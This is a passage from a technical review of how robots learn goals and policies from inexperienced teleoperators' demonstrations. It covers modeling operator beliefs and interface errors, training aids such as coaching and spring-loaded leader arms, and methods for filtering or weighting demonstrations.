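A learner needs some assumptions that it can't get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions." The Boltzmann model assumes that people tend to choose better options, which rules out a person who systematically chooses worse ones. Jonnavittula and Losey add the assumption that people could have done only things as simple as what they did or simpler. People regularly agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

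Some interface problems don't require such an assumption. In the proof, the learner already knows which actions are possible, and anyone can learn from the manual or by trying a joystick that it moves only one axis at a time. It is harder to establish what an operator can do with the device. A beginner might use a joystick that allows diagonal movement but still produce an L-shaped path because they haven't discovered this. That limit is part of the planner, and an observer can't tell from the path alone whether the beginner was unable to go straight or didn't want to.

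A learner would benefit from assuming that the operator's goal stays the same when the device changes. If the beginner later guided the arm by hand and took the straight path past the vase, this would favor the true goal by about 19 to 1 at β = 5, more than enough to outweigh the evidence from one L-shaped path. A learner can also try to estimate how the operator expects the robot to respond to commands. Either approach adds information about the operator that the joystick recordings don't contain.

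### An experiment still to be done

No study published so far, including in 2025 and 2026, appears to have held the demonstrator's goal fixed and measured how familiarity with an interface changes the goal that a reward learner infers. The claim that inexperience leads the learner to infer the wrong goal therefore rests on calculations, simulations and experiments that varied something other than familiarity.

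Jonnavittula and Losey come closest, because they fixed the goals and knew the device's limits, but they compared learning methods rather than devices or levels of practice. Li and colleagues compared three devices, and Yamaguchi and colleagues compared what novices saw on the screen, but both trained policies by imitation and did not infer goals. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) tried to improve people's teaching directly. Trainees used a slider to score a robot's actions while a second slider showed the ideal score. Their skill changed, but they gave the robot scores rather than demonstrations.

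The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask beginners to move a gripper by the shortest route and tell them that a nearby vase doesn't matter. The beginners would demonstrate the task with a joystick in their first few minutes and again after several hours of practice, and also by guiding the arm by hand. The researchers would then apply the same reward learner to each set of demonstrations and compare the weight it gives to the vase. If the weight fell with practice, inexperience would be the likely cause. If it stayed high with the joystick but was near zero with hand-guiding, the device would be the cause. Half the scenes should have the vase on the L-shaped path, so the researchers can tell a habit of moving in L shapes from a habit of steering wide of obstacles.

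## Inferring goals with a model of the operator and the interface

A command that looks like a mistake may have been a sensible choice, given what the operator expected the robot to do. Suppose a beginner uses a SpaceMouse to move a gripper to a cup 10 cm away. The beginner releases the knob once the gripper has moved 10 cm, expecting it to stop immediately, but it coasts another 2 cm. That expectation is part of the beginner's internal model, their belief about how the robot will respond to a command. The recording contains only the release and the gripper stopping at 12 cm.

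A reward learner can draw opposite conclusions from this recording, depending on the internal model it assumes. Suppose the goal is to stop at either 10 or 12 cm, each centimeter of error costs 1 point, and the operator can let go at 8, 10 or 12 cm. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives these probabilities for letting go at 10 cm:

| What the learner assumes the operator expected | If the goal is 10 cm | If the goal is 12 cm |
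|---|---|---|
| The gripper coasts for 2 cm | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| The gripper stops dead | 0.79 | 0.12 |

The recording favors the wrong goal by 6.7 to 1 under the first assumption and the right goal by the same odds under the second.

### Learning beliefs from practice tasks

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates an operator's beliefs from practice tasks with known goals. If the goal is known to be a cup at 10 cm, for example, a consistent overshoot can be evidence about what the operator expected. The learner then uses the estimated beliefs to infer the goal of a new task.

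The usual way to learn how a robot responds is to fit a model to recorded triples of state, action and next state. That doesn't work for beliefs, because the recorded next state is what the robot did and not what the operator expected. The only trace of the expectation is the operator's choice of action. The algorithm assumes that in state s the operator picks action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

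This is the Boltzmann model applied to one action at a time, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. Q(s, a) is the soft Q-value, a score for how well the operator expects things to go after action a, including everything that happens later. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, R is the reward for that step, V is the value of being in a state, and γ discounts later rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the robot's real behavior and estimates R. Reddy and colleagues already know R on the practice tasks, so they estimate T instead, which here represents how the operator believes the robot behaves.

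Each practice task has its own Q-values, because an action that is good for one goal may be bad for another. All the tasks share a single T, because the operator's beliefs about the robot don't depend on the goal.

The algorithm has to fit the Q-values and T together. Q-values that could take any value would explain any set of actions, and they would reveal nothing about beliefs. The equation for Q supplies the missing link. Let δ(s, a) be the difference between its two sides. The ideal solution makes the recorded actions as probable as possible while keeping δ at zero everywhere. This is hard to compute, so the algorithm tolerates small violations and charges for them:

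cost = −Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is essentially the loss that behavioral cloning minimizes. The second runs over all states and actions, and ρ sets how heavily violations are penalized. When the state is continuous, such as a gripper's position, the algorithm checks only a random sample of states and assumes that the operator expects a single outcome from each action.

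A reward learner can include the believed T in its model of the operator when it infers the goal of a new task. An assistance system can use the believed T without inferring the overall goal. It works out where the operator expected a command to lead, then sends the robot the command that actually leads there. For example, when the beginner lets go of the SpaceMouse at 10 cm, the system would brake.

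### Why one practice task is not enough

With only one practice task, the algorithm can explain the operator's actions with a belief about the interface that nobody holds. Suppose the cup is five squares to the left of the gripper and the operator keeps pressing "left". These presses would look excellent if the operator believed that a single press moves the gripper five squares. A second practice task, with the cup one square to the left, counts against that explanation, because the operator presses "left" again even though a five-square jump would overshoot the cup by four. The more goals the operator practices, the fewer beliefs can explain all the actions.

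Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs themselves. Their "action intent" prior assumes that when the operator gives command a, they mean some real command b:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a)

Here f is the probability that the operator meant b, and T_real describes how the robot actually responds. Under this formula, the operator expects only outcomes that the robot could produce in one step, which rules out the jump to the cup. This prior suits someone who has mixed up two buttons. But if no command can make the gripper stop instantly, the formula can't represent the SpaceMouse beginner's expectation that it will.

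### Simulated operators with wrong beliefs

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users, whose beliefs they had chosen and therefore knew. In one test, a user pressed four buttons to move around a seven-by-seven grid. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, which gave up to 49 practice tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations each. One user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, and another mixed them up differently in different parts of the grid.

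The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of practice tasks grew. The action intent prior helped when the mix-up was the same in every square, but its effects varied when the mix-up differed between squares. A uniform mix-up was also much easier to learn, because a press in one square gives information about all the others.

A second test was closer to the SpaceMouse example. The simulated user believed the arrow keys set the speed of a moving point, which would stop when the keys were released. The keys actually accelerated the point, so it kept drifting after release. Without help, the user steered the point back and forth past the target or out of the area. The algorithm correctly recovered both false beliefs from 49 practice tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each.

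Reddy and colleagues returned to the grid to test reward learning, with the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. They ran the same inverse reinforcement learning method with and without the estimated beliefs, then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how much of the true reward the policy collected. The method learned the right reward with the estimated beliefs, but failed in its standard version, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did.

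The standard version fails because it assumes that users know what the buttons do. If a user wants to go left but presses a button that moves them down, they repeatedly end up at the bottom of the grid, and the learner infers that they want to be there.

A third method in the comparison estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time, without practice tasks. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. It was a variant of an approach from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which had already distinguished a person's reward, their beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics. Its poor result fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from their errors. Practice tasks help by adding the assumption that beliefs carry over from a task with a known goal to one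 with an unknown goal.

These conditions favor the method because the simulated users chose their actions exactly as the algorithm assumes and gave far more demonstrations than a person would.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues then tested the assistance system on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Each of the nine possible flag positions served as a practice task. After 9 to 18 practice episodes, each person played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied by person.

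The researchers could not write down the game's physics as a formula, so they drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed. The algorithm estimated the probability that players' beliefs matched each setting. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. People played as though the game were slower and gravity weaker than they really were.

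With assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also felt more in control, with average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This study did not test whether the algorithm could infer an unknown goal from a person's play. The players knew the objective, the practice rewards were known, and the study measured landings and crashes. The evidence that corrected beliefs lead to correct rewards therefore comes only from the simulated grid.

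The players also may not have held the belief that the algorithm inferred. Someone who knows how fast the spacecraft falls but reacts late will also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistance cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and players switched between actions 84 times a minute with it, compared with 18 without. Slowing the game might have helped them whatever they believed, and the study had no condition that only slowed the game.

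It hardly matters which explanation is right for assistance, but it matters more for a reward learner that applies the estimate elsewhere. A belief about speed should affect slow, careful tasks as well as fast ones, whereas late reactions should do little harm when there is plenty of time.

### Intended and measured commands

An operator may also know what a command does and still fail to give it. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) studied this in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that people with severe motor impairments can use to control a wheelchair or robot. The device recognizes only hard and soft puffs and hard and soft sips. Two of these commands move the robot back and forth along one axis, and the other two switch the axis. A slightly too soft puff can therefore move the robot when the user meant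 to switch axes.

The model separates three things: the action a that the user wants, the command φ_i that they intend to give, and the command φ_m that the device measures. A user can go wrong by forgetting which command produces the action, or by breathing too hard or too softly. The probability that they wanted action a is

P(a | φ_m) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(φ_m | φ_i) × P(φ_i | a)

where the sum runs over the commands they might have intended. P(φ_i | a) describes the user's memory of the controls and P(φ_m | φ_i) describes their breath control. P(a) is how likely the user is to want the action at that point in the task.

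Suppose a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff switches direction. The user remembers the right command 95% of the time. An intended hard puff comes out soft 20% of the time, and an intended soft puff comes out hard 5% of the time. The device measures a soft puff. At a corner, where the user wants to switch direction 90% of the time, the probability that they meant to switch is

(0.9 × 0.2375) / (0.9 × 0.2375 + 0.1 × 0.9125) ≈ 70%

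The chance of measuring a soft puff is 0.2375 when the user wants to switch (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.95) and 0.9125 when they want to move. On a straight stretch, the user wants to switch only 10% of the time, so the probability that a soft puff means "switch" is 3%.

If the most probable intended command differs from the measured one and the model's confidence is high enough, the system intervenes. Gopinath and colleagues compared two versions, one that blocks the measured command and one that replaces it.

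Ten people took part. To fit each person's model of the controls, the researchers showed them an action and asked which command would produce it. To fit the model of their breath, the researchers named a command and asked them to give it. Participants then steered a simulated robot along set paths, moving it in two directions and rotating it, with 50 seconds per trial. They did 120 trials with each kind of assistance and 120 with none.

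Replacing commands gave the shortest times, and it significantly raised the success rate and reduced the workload that people reported. Blocking commands made trials slower than no assistance, because people repeated a wrong command and the system kept blocking it. Without assistance, they could sometimes reach the right direction by switching the wrong way twice. In successful trials, people with either kind of assistance made the minimum of five switches, while those without it made up to three times as many.

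The system knew the path, and therefore which action was right at each moment, so it used a known goal to correct the commands. A reward learner has to infer the goal from the commands. It could still use the two personal models, by adding up the probabilities of all the commands the operator might have intended under each candidate goal. A soft puff at a corner would then be only weak evidence that the operator wanted to go straight on.

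Gopinath and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which they restricted a joystick and a set of head-operated switches to the same few commands as the sip-and-puff device. People performed about equally with all three, and worse than with the normal joystick and switch mappings. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the small set of commands, not from having to breathe into a straw.

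### Assistance without a known path

Later work from the same laboratory removes the need to know the user's path. Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024), in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, used sip-and-puff control with a real seven-jointed arm. Their system predicts where each command would take the gripper. If the gripper would hit a known object, the system treats the command as unintended and looks for a more likely one, based on the user's previous action and the time since. If its confidence is low, it blocks the command.

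Two people with spinal cord injuries used the arm to take a cup from a shelf and put it on a table, twice with assistance and twice without.

| | First participant, without | First participant, with | Second participant, without | Second participant, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Mode switches | 34 and 49 | 33 and 61 | 135 and 126 | 171 and 206 |
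| Time (s) | 119 and 167 | 124 and 149 | 455 and 528 | 350 and 351 |

The system replaced or blocked any command that it predicted would cause a collision, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that it understood what people meant. Participants switched modes (changed which part of the arm's motion the straw controls) more often, and Nejati Javaremi and colleagues say wrong guesses about the intended action may be one reason. Participants also found the robot obstructive.

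The study found a practical problem with measuring beliefs. The first participant became confused when asked to name the command for each action, so the model of what she knew was noisy, but she completed the task every time. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues concluded that such tests have to resemble real use of the robot. A quiz about the controls may not measure the knowledge people use when they steer.

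*Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* (Loke and Argall, 2025) instead trained a neural network to infer the intended command from the pattern of breath signals over time. The network needs no information about the robot or the task. In a study of people with spinal cord injuries, it reduced collisions, and participants preferred it to ordinary teleoperation. It could help clean up recordings before reward learning, because it corrects unintended breath signals without first assuming a goal.

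### Correcting each person's habits

A system can also correct a person's errors without identifying their causes. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) presents such a method, MIND MELD, for use with DAgger, where a person corrects the learner's own attempts. In the study, 34 people watched recorded drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. The car did not respond to the wheel, which makes it easy to turn too far or too late.

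Each person labeled 12 drives. A path planner and a steering controller supplied the correct label at every moment. A neural network learned to predict the difference between a person's label and the correct one, using a short list of numbers that summarized that person's style. Correcting people's labels with these predictions improved them by 63% on a drive held back from training.

The style numbers correlated strongly with whether someone turned too far or too little (−0.69) and whether they turned early or late (0.70), but not significantly with driving or video game experience. A questionnaire about experience may therefore be a poor substitute for watching how a person uses the device.

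MIND MELD needs known answers for its calibration drives, just as the algorithm by Reddy and colleagues needs practice tasks with known goals. MIND MELD also assumes that each task has one best solution. Schrum and colleagues give the example of a driver who prefers the scenic route. A correction trained on shortest paths could mistake that preference for a bad habit and remove it. The study measured label quality but did not train a driving policy on the corrected labels.

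### When the assumed goal or belief is wrong

Practice tasks work only if the operator pursues only the assigned goal. Suppose the practice reward depends only on how quickly the gripper reaches a cup, but the operator slows down early for fear of knocking it over. Because the reward doesn't include caution, the algorithm may instead infer that the operator expects the gripper to coast a long way. This error will then distort the goals it infers on every later task. Calibrating a model of RoboCrowd's visitors this way would have been difficult, because they spent over a third of their time playing.

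Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle learn a person's beliefs without practice goals, when the rewards are unknown, but that this usually makes the problem too hard. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the beliefs together, using a prior for how accurate the person's beliefs are. Their method outperformed other leading ones in simulated robot tasks, and the policies were robust under a prior that the person understood the environment very well. That prior is reasonable for an expert but not for someone who has just started using a joystick.

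*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another kind of outside knowledge that can identify a reward exactly: a known policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Leaving the joystick alone would not qualify if the operator wants to finish quickly, because waiting would then have a negative reward.

The list of possible beliefs can also be wrong. In their continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues described beliefs with at most seven parameters, and they say that using more would require better ways of ruling out implausible beliefs. A beginner with a robot arm could be wrong about the direction of each rotation, the delay, the coasting and the limits of every joint. If the real misunderstanding isn't on the list, the algorithm will pick the closest belief that is, as it may have done when it attributed late reactions to a belief that the game ran more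 slowly.

Collecting more data won't necessarily fix such an error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which people compare pairs of robot motions and the learner's model of the world is inaccurate. The inaccuracy adds an error to the learned reward on top of the usual error from limited data.

### Operators who are still learning

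The algorithm by Reddy and colleagues also assumes that the operator's beliefs stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for people who have practiced with a system but still find it unintuitive. The assumption describes beginners poorly, because their performance can improve steeply within a few trials, as it did in the simulated eye surgery. In a later version of their paper, Gopinath and colleagues likewise leave fatigue and learning to future work.

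An outdated estimate of what the operator expects can be worse than none. Suppose the SpaceMouse beginner does the practice tasks in the first hour, and the algorithm correctly learns that they expect the gripper to stop immediately when they let go. By the third hour, the operator knows that the gripper coasts, so they let go at 8 cm and it stops at the cup, at 10 cm. An algorithm that still uses the first-hour estimate infers that the operator was aiming for 8 cm. A standard algorithm, which assumes that people understand the robot, would correctly infer 10 cm.

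Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model how beliefs change. They write the operator's belief at each moment as

belief now = f(first belief, everything the operator has seen and done since)

and train a neural network to approximate f. The network never sees the beliefs themselves. The training procedure looks for a starting belief and a learning rule that together make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In principle, it would have to work out the best behavior afresh every time the belief changes, which would take far too long. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the robot's response is linear and the reward is quadratic, which gives a direct formula for the best action.

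In simulations where the beliefs were known, the network predicted them more accurately as it trained. The researchers then fitted a learning model to 12 people controlling a robot arm with finger gestures, and used it to teach 10 others. Software made the arm lag in one direction, and participants had to guide it to four known points. In one condition, the robot blended its own commands with the participants' commands, exaggerating the lag at first so participants would notice it.

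With this teaching, people's commands were closer to optimal (p = 0.001), but people did not feel that they controlled or understood the robot any better. The gap between the conditions did not clearly change from the first half of a session to the second (p = 0.098), so the study is stronger evidence of better control than of faster learning. The study used one average learning model for everyone, and because the goals were known, it did not test whether tracking beliefs helps a learner infer goals.

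Goals can change during a recording too. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) notes that operators linger in one pose, move inconsistently and switch between goals, so it models their movement with sudden jumps. *I See What You Want* (2026) uses camera images and teleoperation history to predict the current action and its purpose separately, because the same action can serve different goals. As described, neither approach models what the operator believes about the robot.

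Inferring goals is harder when the learner allows both the operator's beliefs and goals to change than when it allows only one to change. An operator who used to let go at 10 cm and now lets go at 8 cm may have learned about the coasting, or may want to stop somewhere nearer. Repeating a practice task between demonstrations could distinguish these explanations. If the operator also lets go earlier for a cup that hasn't moved, their belief has probably changed.

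## Collecting and selecting better demonstrations

Modeling an operator's beliefs requires calibration tasks and many assumptions. A more direct approach is to record better demonstrations, by training operators or changing the device, and then remove or down-weight recordings that still look poor.

### Practice and instruction

Practice helps, but a fixed amount of it doesn't make a beginner an expert. The novices in the PointHand study had all succeeded 20 times in practice, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that those who saw the real shape of the hand still moved the wrist 30% farther than the experts did and rotated it 59% more. A count of successes doesn't measure how cleanly someone does the task. Path length or smoothness would be a stricter test on practice tasks, where the goal is known.

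Written instructions can describe the motion operators should aim for. *TacMind* (2026), a benchmark for robots that use touch, tells operators to avoid needless motion, sudden acceleration, frequent stops and back-and-forth corrections, but to keep any motion that safety or robustness requires. Narayanan and colleagues say that novices often understand what a good demonstration looks like but can't produce one reliably, because they have to coordinate many joints with a poor sense of depth. They also cite earlier work in which novices misjudged which demonstrations were most useful, and interactive guidance improved both their teaching and what the robot learned.

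### Feedback after each attempt

Narayanan and colleagues at Siemens built their coaching system to advise operators immediately after each attempt. The operators controlled a humanoid robot through a VR headset that tracked their hands.

The system checks each attempt in two ways. Every 2.5 seconds, a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) compares recent camera images with captioned images from an expert's demonstration. It estimates which subtask the operator has reached, and the system calculates

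progress = (100 / L) × (i − 1 + c / 100)

where L is the number of subtasks, i is the current one and c is the percentage of it that is complete. Halfway through the third of four subtasks, progress is 62.5%. The system flags the attempt if progress keeps falling or the operator goes back and forth between subtasks. Separately, it computes the jerk, stalling, gripper chatter and saturation measures described earlier and combines them into a score from 0 to 10.

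A language model then writes a short note on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change. For example, when the robot kept failing to pass an object between its hands, the advice was to grip the object at its far edge and leave room for the other hand.

In a test on 100 recorded attempts, the system caught 24 of the 28 that an expert had judged as failures and wrongly flagged two of the 72 successes. Feedback arrived 43 seconds after a typical attempt, or 20 seconds if the analysis started during the recording. The expert was faster, at 15 seconds, so the system's advantage is that it doesn't require an expert on hand.

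Three novices then tried the system and made 30 attempts at each task they did. In the first task, the robot put an object in a box. In the second, it passed an object from one hand to the other and dropped it in a bin. An attempt counted as a success if it had no more than three errors.

| | Feedback | Average time | Quality score | Major errors | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, operator 1 | Yes | 41.6 s | 8.8 | 1.0 | 93% |
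| Task 1, operator 3 | Yes | 49.2 s | 8.8 | 1.25 | 80% |
| Task 2, operator 1 | No | 45.4 s | 8.2 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Task 2, operator 2 | No | 71.8 s | 5.6 | 2.9 | 53% |
| Task 2, operator 3 | Yes | 51.0 s | 9.4 | 1.4 | 87% |

On the second task, the operator with feedback had the highest quality score and success rate. But that operator scored only 1.2 points higher in quality than the better of the two operators without feedback, who differed from each other by 2.6 points. Ordinary differences between people could therefore explain the result.

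The system that gave the advice also produced the quality score, so the score partly measures how well people followed that advice. Narayanan and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not train a policy on the recordings, so it is still unknown whether the feedback leads to better robots.

### A leader arm with springs

A seven-jointed arm can hold its gripper in one pose with its elbow in many different positions. On an ordinary leader arm, gravity and friction let the elbow drift, so demonstrations that look identical at the gripper contain different joint angles. Ichiwara, Kaida and Ishida (2026), in *Hardware-as-Regularization*, added a 3D-printed spring to each joint that pulls it toward a chosen neutral angle. If operators settle into the posture that takes the least effort, the joint angles q minimize

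½ Σ k × (q − q₀)²

among all the postures that put the gripper where the operator wants it. Here k is a spring's stiffness and q₀ is its neutral angle. Suppose two joint angles have to add up to 60° and both springs are neutral at 0°. Without springs, 10° and 50° would do as well as 45° and 15°. With equal springs, the arm settles at 30° and 30°, and if the first spring is twice as stiff, it settles at 20° and 40°.

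One expert and four novices used the device to move a simulated arm to a series of poses. The standard deviation of the joint angles averaged 20.1° without springs, 10.3° with motors programmed to act like springs, and 5.2° with physical springs. The physical springs reduced the variation for all five people.

The expert then used each device to record 60 demonstrations of picking and placing an object and 80 of stacking blocks. Ichiwara and colleagues trained a policy on each set and tested it 30 times.

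| Task | No springs | Motors acting as springs | Springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 53.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Stacking blocks | 36.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

The expert used the arm without springs last, so a lack of practice can't explain its poor results. But the test put that arm at a disadvantage because the expert had to work one-handed, while people usually support an ordinary leader arm with their free hand. About 20 of some 160 attempts ended in an emergency stop. The gap may be smaller in normal use.

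The springs make posture consistent, but they don't help an operator choose where to grasp or when to let go. The policies were trained only on the expert's data, so the benefit for novices' data is untested. Because the springs pull the elbow toward its neutral position, a reward learner that takes posture into account could wrongly infer that the operator wanted it there.

### TypeTele and handheld grippers

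Hand retargeting, which copies the operator's finger movements, is the usual way to control a multi-fingered robot hand, but the robot's different proportions often lead to a weak grip or colliding fingers. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TypeTele*, replaced retargeting with a library of 30 types of hand pose, each with an open and a closed version. A language model picks a type from a camera image and the operator's spoken request. The operator then opens and closes their own hand, and each robot joint follows

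joint angle = open angle + p × (closed angle − open angle)

where p measures how far the operator's fingers have closed, from 0 to 1.

Ten people with varying experience each tried two of nine tasks. When pouring from a pan, they succeeded in 14.2% of attempts with the usual method and 83.0% with TypeTele. Five of the tasks, including cutting with scissors and lifting a heavy kettle, were impossible with the usual method and had success rates of 69.6% to 95.2% with TypeTele. Lin and colleagues also trained policies on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each method. In ten tests each, the pouring policy trained on data from the usual method succeeded once, and the one trained on TypeTele data succeeded nine times. Both policies for moving a tennis ball succeeded every time.

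The operators may not be the only reason for the better policies. In TypeTele the fingers move only between two fixed poses, which is probably easier for a policy to learn, however skilled the operator. Because of this restriction, the system also has to pick a suitable type, which it did in about 92% of tests. Unless the operator asked for a particular grasp, the language model chose the one recorded, so a learner would be wrong to treat it as evidence of the operator's preference.

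Handheld grippers go further by removing the robot. *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (2019) explored this idea with instrumented tongs, meant to combine the ease of working by hand with the practical advantages of guiding a robot's arm. As described earlier, working without the robot is much faster than teleoperation, but many recordings are unusable because the operator can't tell which motions the robot can repeat.

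### Path, jerk and repeatability

Even with good devices, operators produce some poor recordings, so projects often filter the data they collect. The easiest filters to apply use only the recorded motion. *Consistency Matters* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists ten measures, including path length, jerk, effort, closeness to the joint limits, and legibility, which is how early an observer could guess the goal from the motion.

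They recommend looking at how much these measures vary between demonstrations, because good values depend on the task. Someone steering around a box needs a longer path than someone reaching across an empty table. One way to measure repeatability is to divide the standard deviation by the mean. An operator whose three paths are 90, 100 and 110 cm long gets 0.1, while one whose paths are 50, 100 and 150 cm long gets 0.5.

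Sakr and colleagues tested the idea with 24 people who guided a robot's arm to press a button and 30 who taught another robot to pick up and place an object. They sorted the demonstrations into consistent and inconsistent groups and trained a model on each. Their measures predicted the success of the trained robots with 70% accuracy in the first study and 89% in the second, and success in new situations with 76% and 91%. This is good evidence that more repeatable demonstrations tend to be easier to learn from, at least when they are hand-guided. But an operator who makes the same detour every time also gets a perfect score for repeatability.

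Smoothness is another popular measure. *Learning from the Best* (2026) argues that it reflects skill in general, because skilled human movement is smooth. Its selection method, RINSE, uses spectral arc length, a measure from rehabilitation medicine that separates a movement's speed into slow and fast fluctuations. Movements with many stops and starts score worse. A second measure compares the path with a smoothed version of itself that allows for contact.

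*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) also analyzes fluctuations, and finds that path length and jerk indicate quality on some tasks and datasets but not on others. Smoothness would also have been a poor filter in the leader-arm experiment, where demonstrations recorded without springs were at least as smooth as those recorded with them but led to much worse policies. Comparing joint angles between demonstrations would have revealed the problem.

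### Mutual information, trial runs and influence

More expensive methods ask what a learner could do with the data. Hejna and colleagues (2025) based their method, DemInf, on mutual information, which measures how much the recorded state says about the action:

mutual information = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before seeing the state, and H(A | S) is what remains afterwards. Suppose an operator uses each hand half the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if the images always show which hand to use, and 0 if they never do. A low value could mean that the operator chose at random, or chose correctly based on something the camera didn't record, like the hidden block in AgiBot's experiment.

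Demo-SCORE, a method from Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, lets the robot try out what it has learned. It works in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy at several stages of its training and note which runs succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict, from the robot's posture at any moment, whether a run will succeed. Check it on runs from a later stage.
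4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, and discard the demonstration if the average is below that of the trial runs.

Chen and colleagues tested this on fitting a square nut onto a peg, using mixtures of demonstrations from a proficient person and from scripts that gripped the nut in other ways. Averaged over six mixtures, success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. With only ten trial runs per stage, it still reached 92.0%. Without checking the classifier on a later stage, success was 88.5%.

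Demo-SCORE improved performance on four real-robot tasks by 15 to 40 percentage points. For example, it dropped demonstrations in which the gripper approached a strawberry from above, because the policy often failed with that strategy. The demonstrators had succeeded with it, so neither a success label nor a skill rating would have revealed the problem.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to RoboCrowd's jelly bean task, where visitors' data had done the most harm. With 124 crowd demonstrations and 100 expert ones, filtering raised the average share of subtasks completed from 27% to 49%, and the robot filled and delivered the cup in 20% of tests instead of none. However, in the original RoboCrowd study, a policy trained on expert data alone scored 48.9 out of 100. The two studies may have scored the task differently, but filtering may not have helped much more than discarding the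 crowd's data would have.

Influence methods estimate how the outcome would change if a given demonstration counted for slightly more in training, without retraining the policy each time. CUPID, described earlier, estimates the effect on the robot's success. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect on how well the policy predicts a separate set of validation demonstrations. It scores each recorded action by its largest effect on any validation example, then combines the scores across each demonstration to reduce noise. This method beat earlier selection methods in simulation and on real robots. However, it uses the validation set as the standard of quality, so if the person who recorded that set has an odd habit, demonstrations with the same habit will score well.

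The table gives one result for each method with a reported gain over using all the data. All the figures except the Demo-SCORE result come from Sahota's *Everyone Is Scoring Robot Data, Nobody Is Looking at It*, an overview published by the data-software company Voxel51.

| Method | What it needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE (smoothness) | Recordings only | Transport, the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations | 39% → 55% |
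| Spectral metric | Recordings only | π0.5 trained on demonstrations by five older adults, 60% kept | 15% → 38% |
| DemInf (mutual information) | A trained model | Can | More than 10 points higher |
| Demo-SCORE (trial runs) | A policy and a robot to run it | Square nut, six mixtures | 79.9% → 94.4% |
| CUPID (influence) | A policy and a robot to run it | A figure-eight task on a real arm | 38 points higher |

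The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but those that need less computation are far faster. The spectral metric ranked 300 demonstrations in 10 seconds, while two learned methods took five or six hours.

These gains seem to conflict with the finding by Xu and colleagues that no selection method significantly beat the full dataset on Can or Square. Differences in the data probably explain much of the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues deliberately included ways of gripping the nut that the policy could not reproduce reliably, and in the robomimic experiments, mixed skill did the most harm on Transport. Filtering is more likely to help when a dataset contains something specific that the policy can't learn.

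### Weighting operators by inferred expertise

A learner can rely more on some operators than others instead of discarding demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, which learns a policy and each operator's expertise at the same time. It needs a record of who gave each demonstration, but no skill ratings.

ILEED gives operator i an expertise between 0 and 1 in state s:

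expertise = σ(f(s) · ω_i)

The numbers in f(s) describe the skills needed in state s, and ω_i describes how good the operator is at each skill. The dot product multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

In the model, every operator aims for the same ideal action and misses it at random. Lower expertise means a wider scatter, so at 0.5 the variance is twice what it would be at 1. Training fits the policy and the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every operator's expertise is 1, this is ordinary behavioral cloning.

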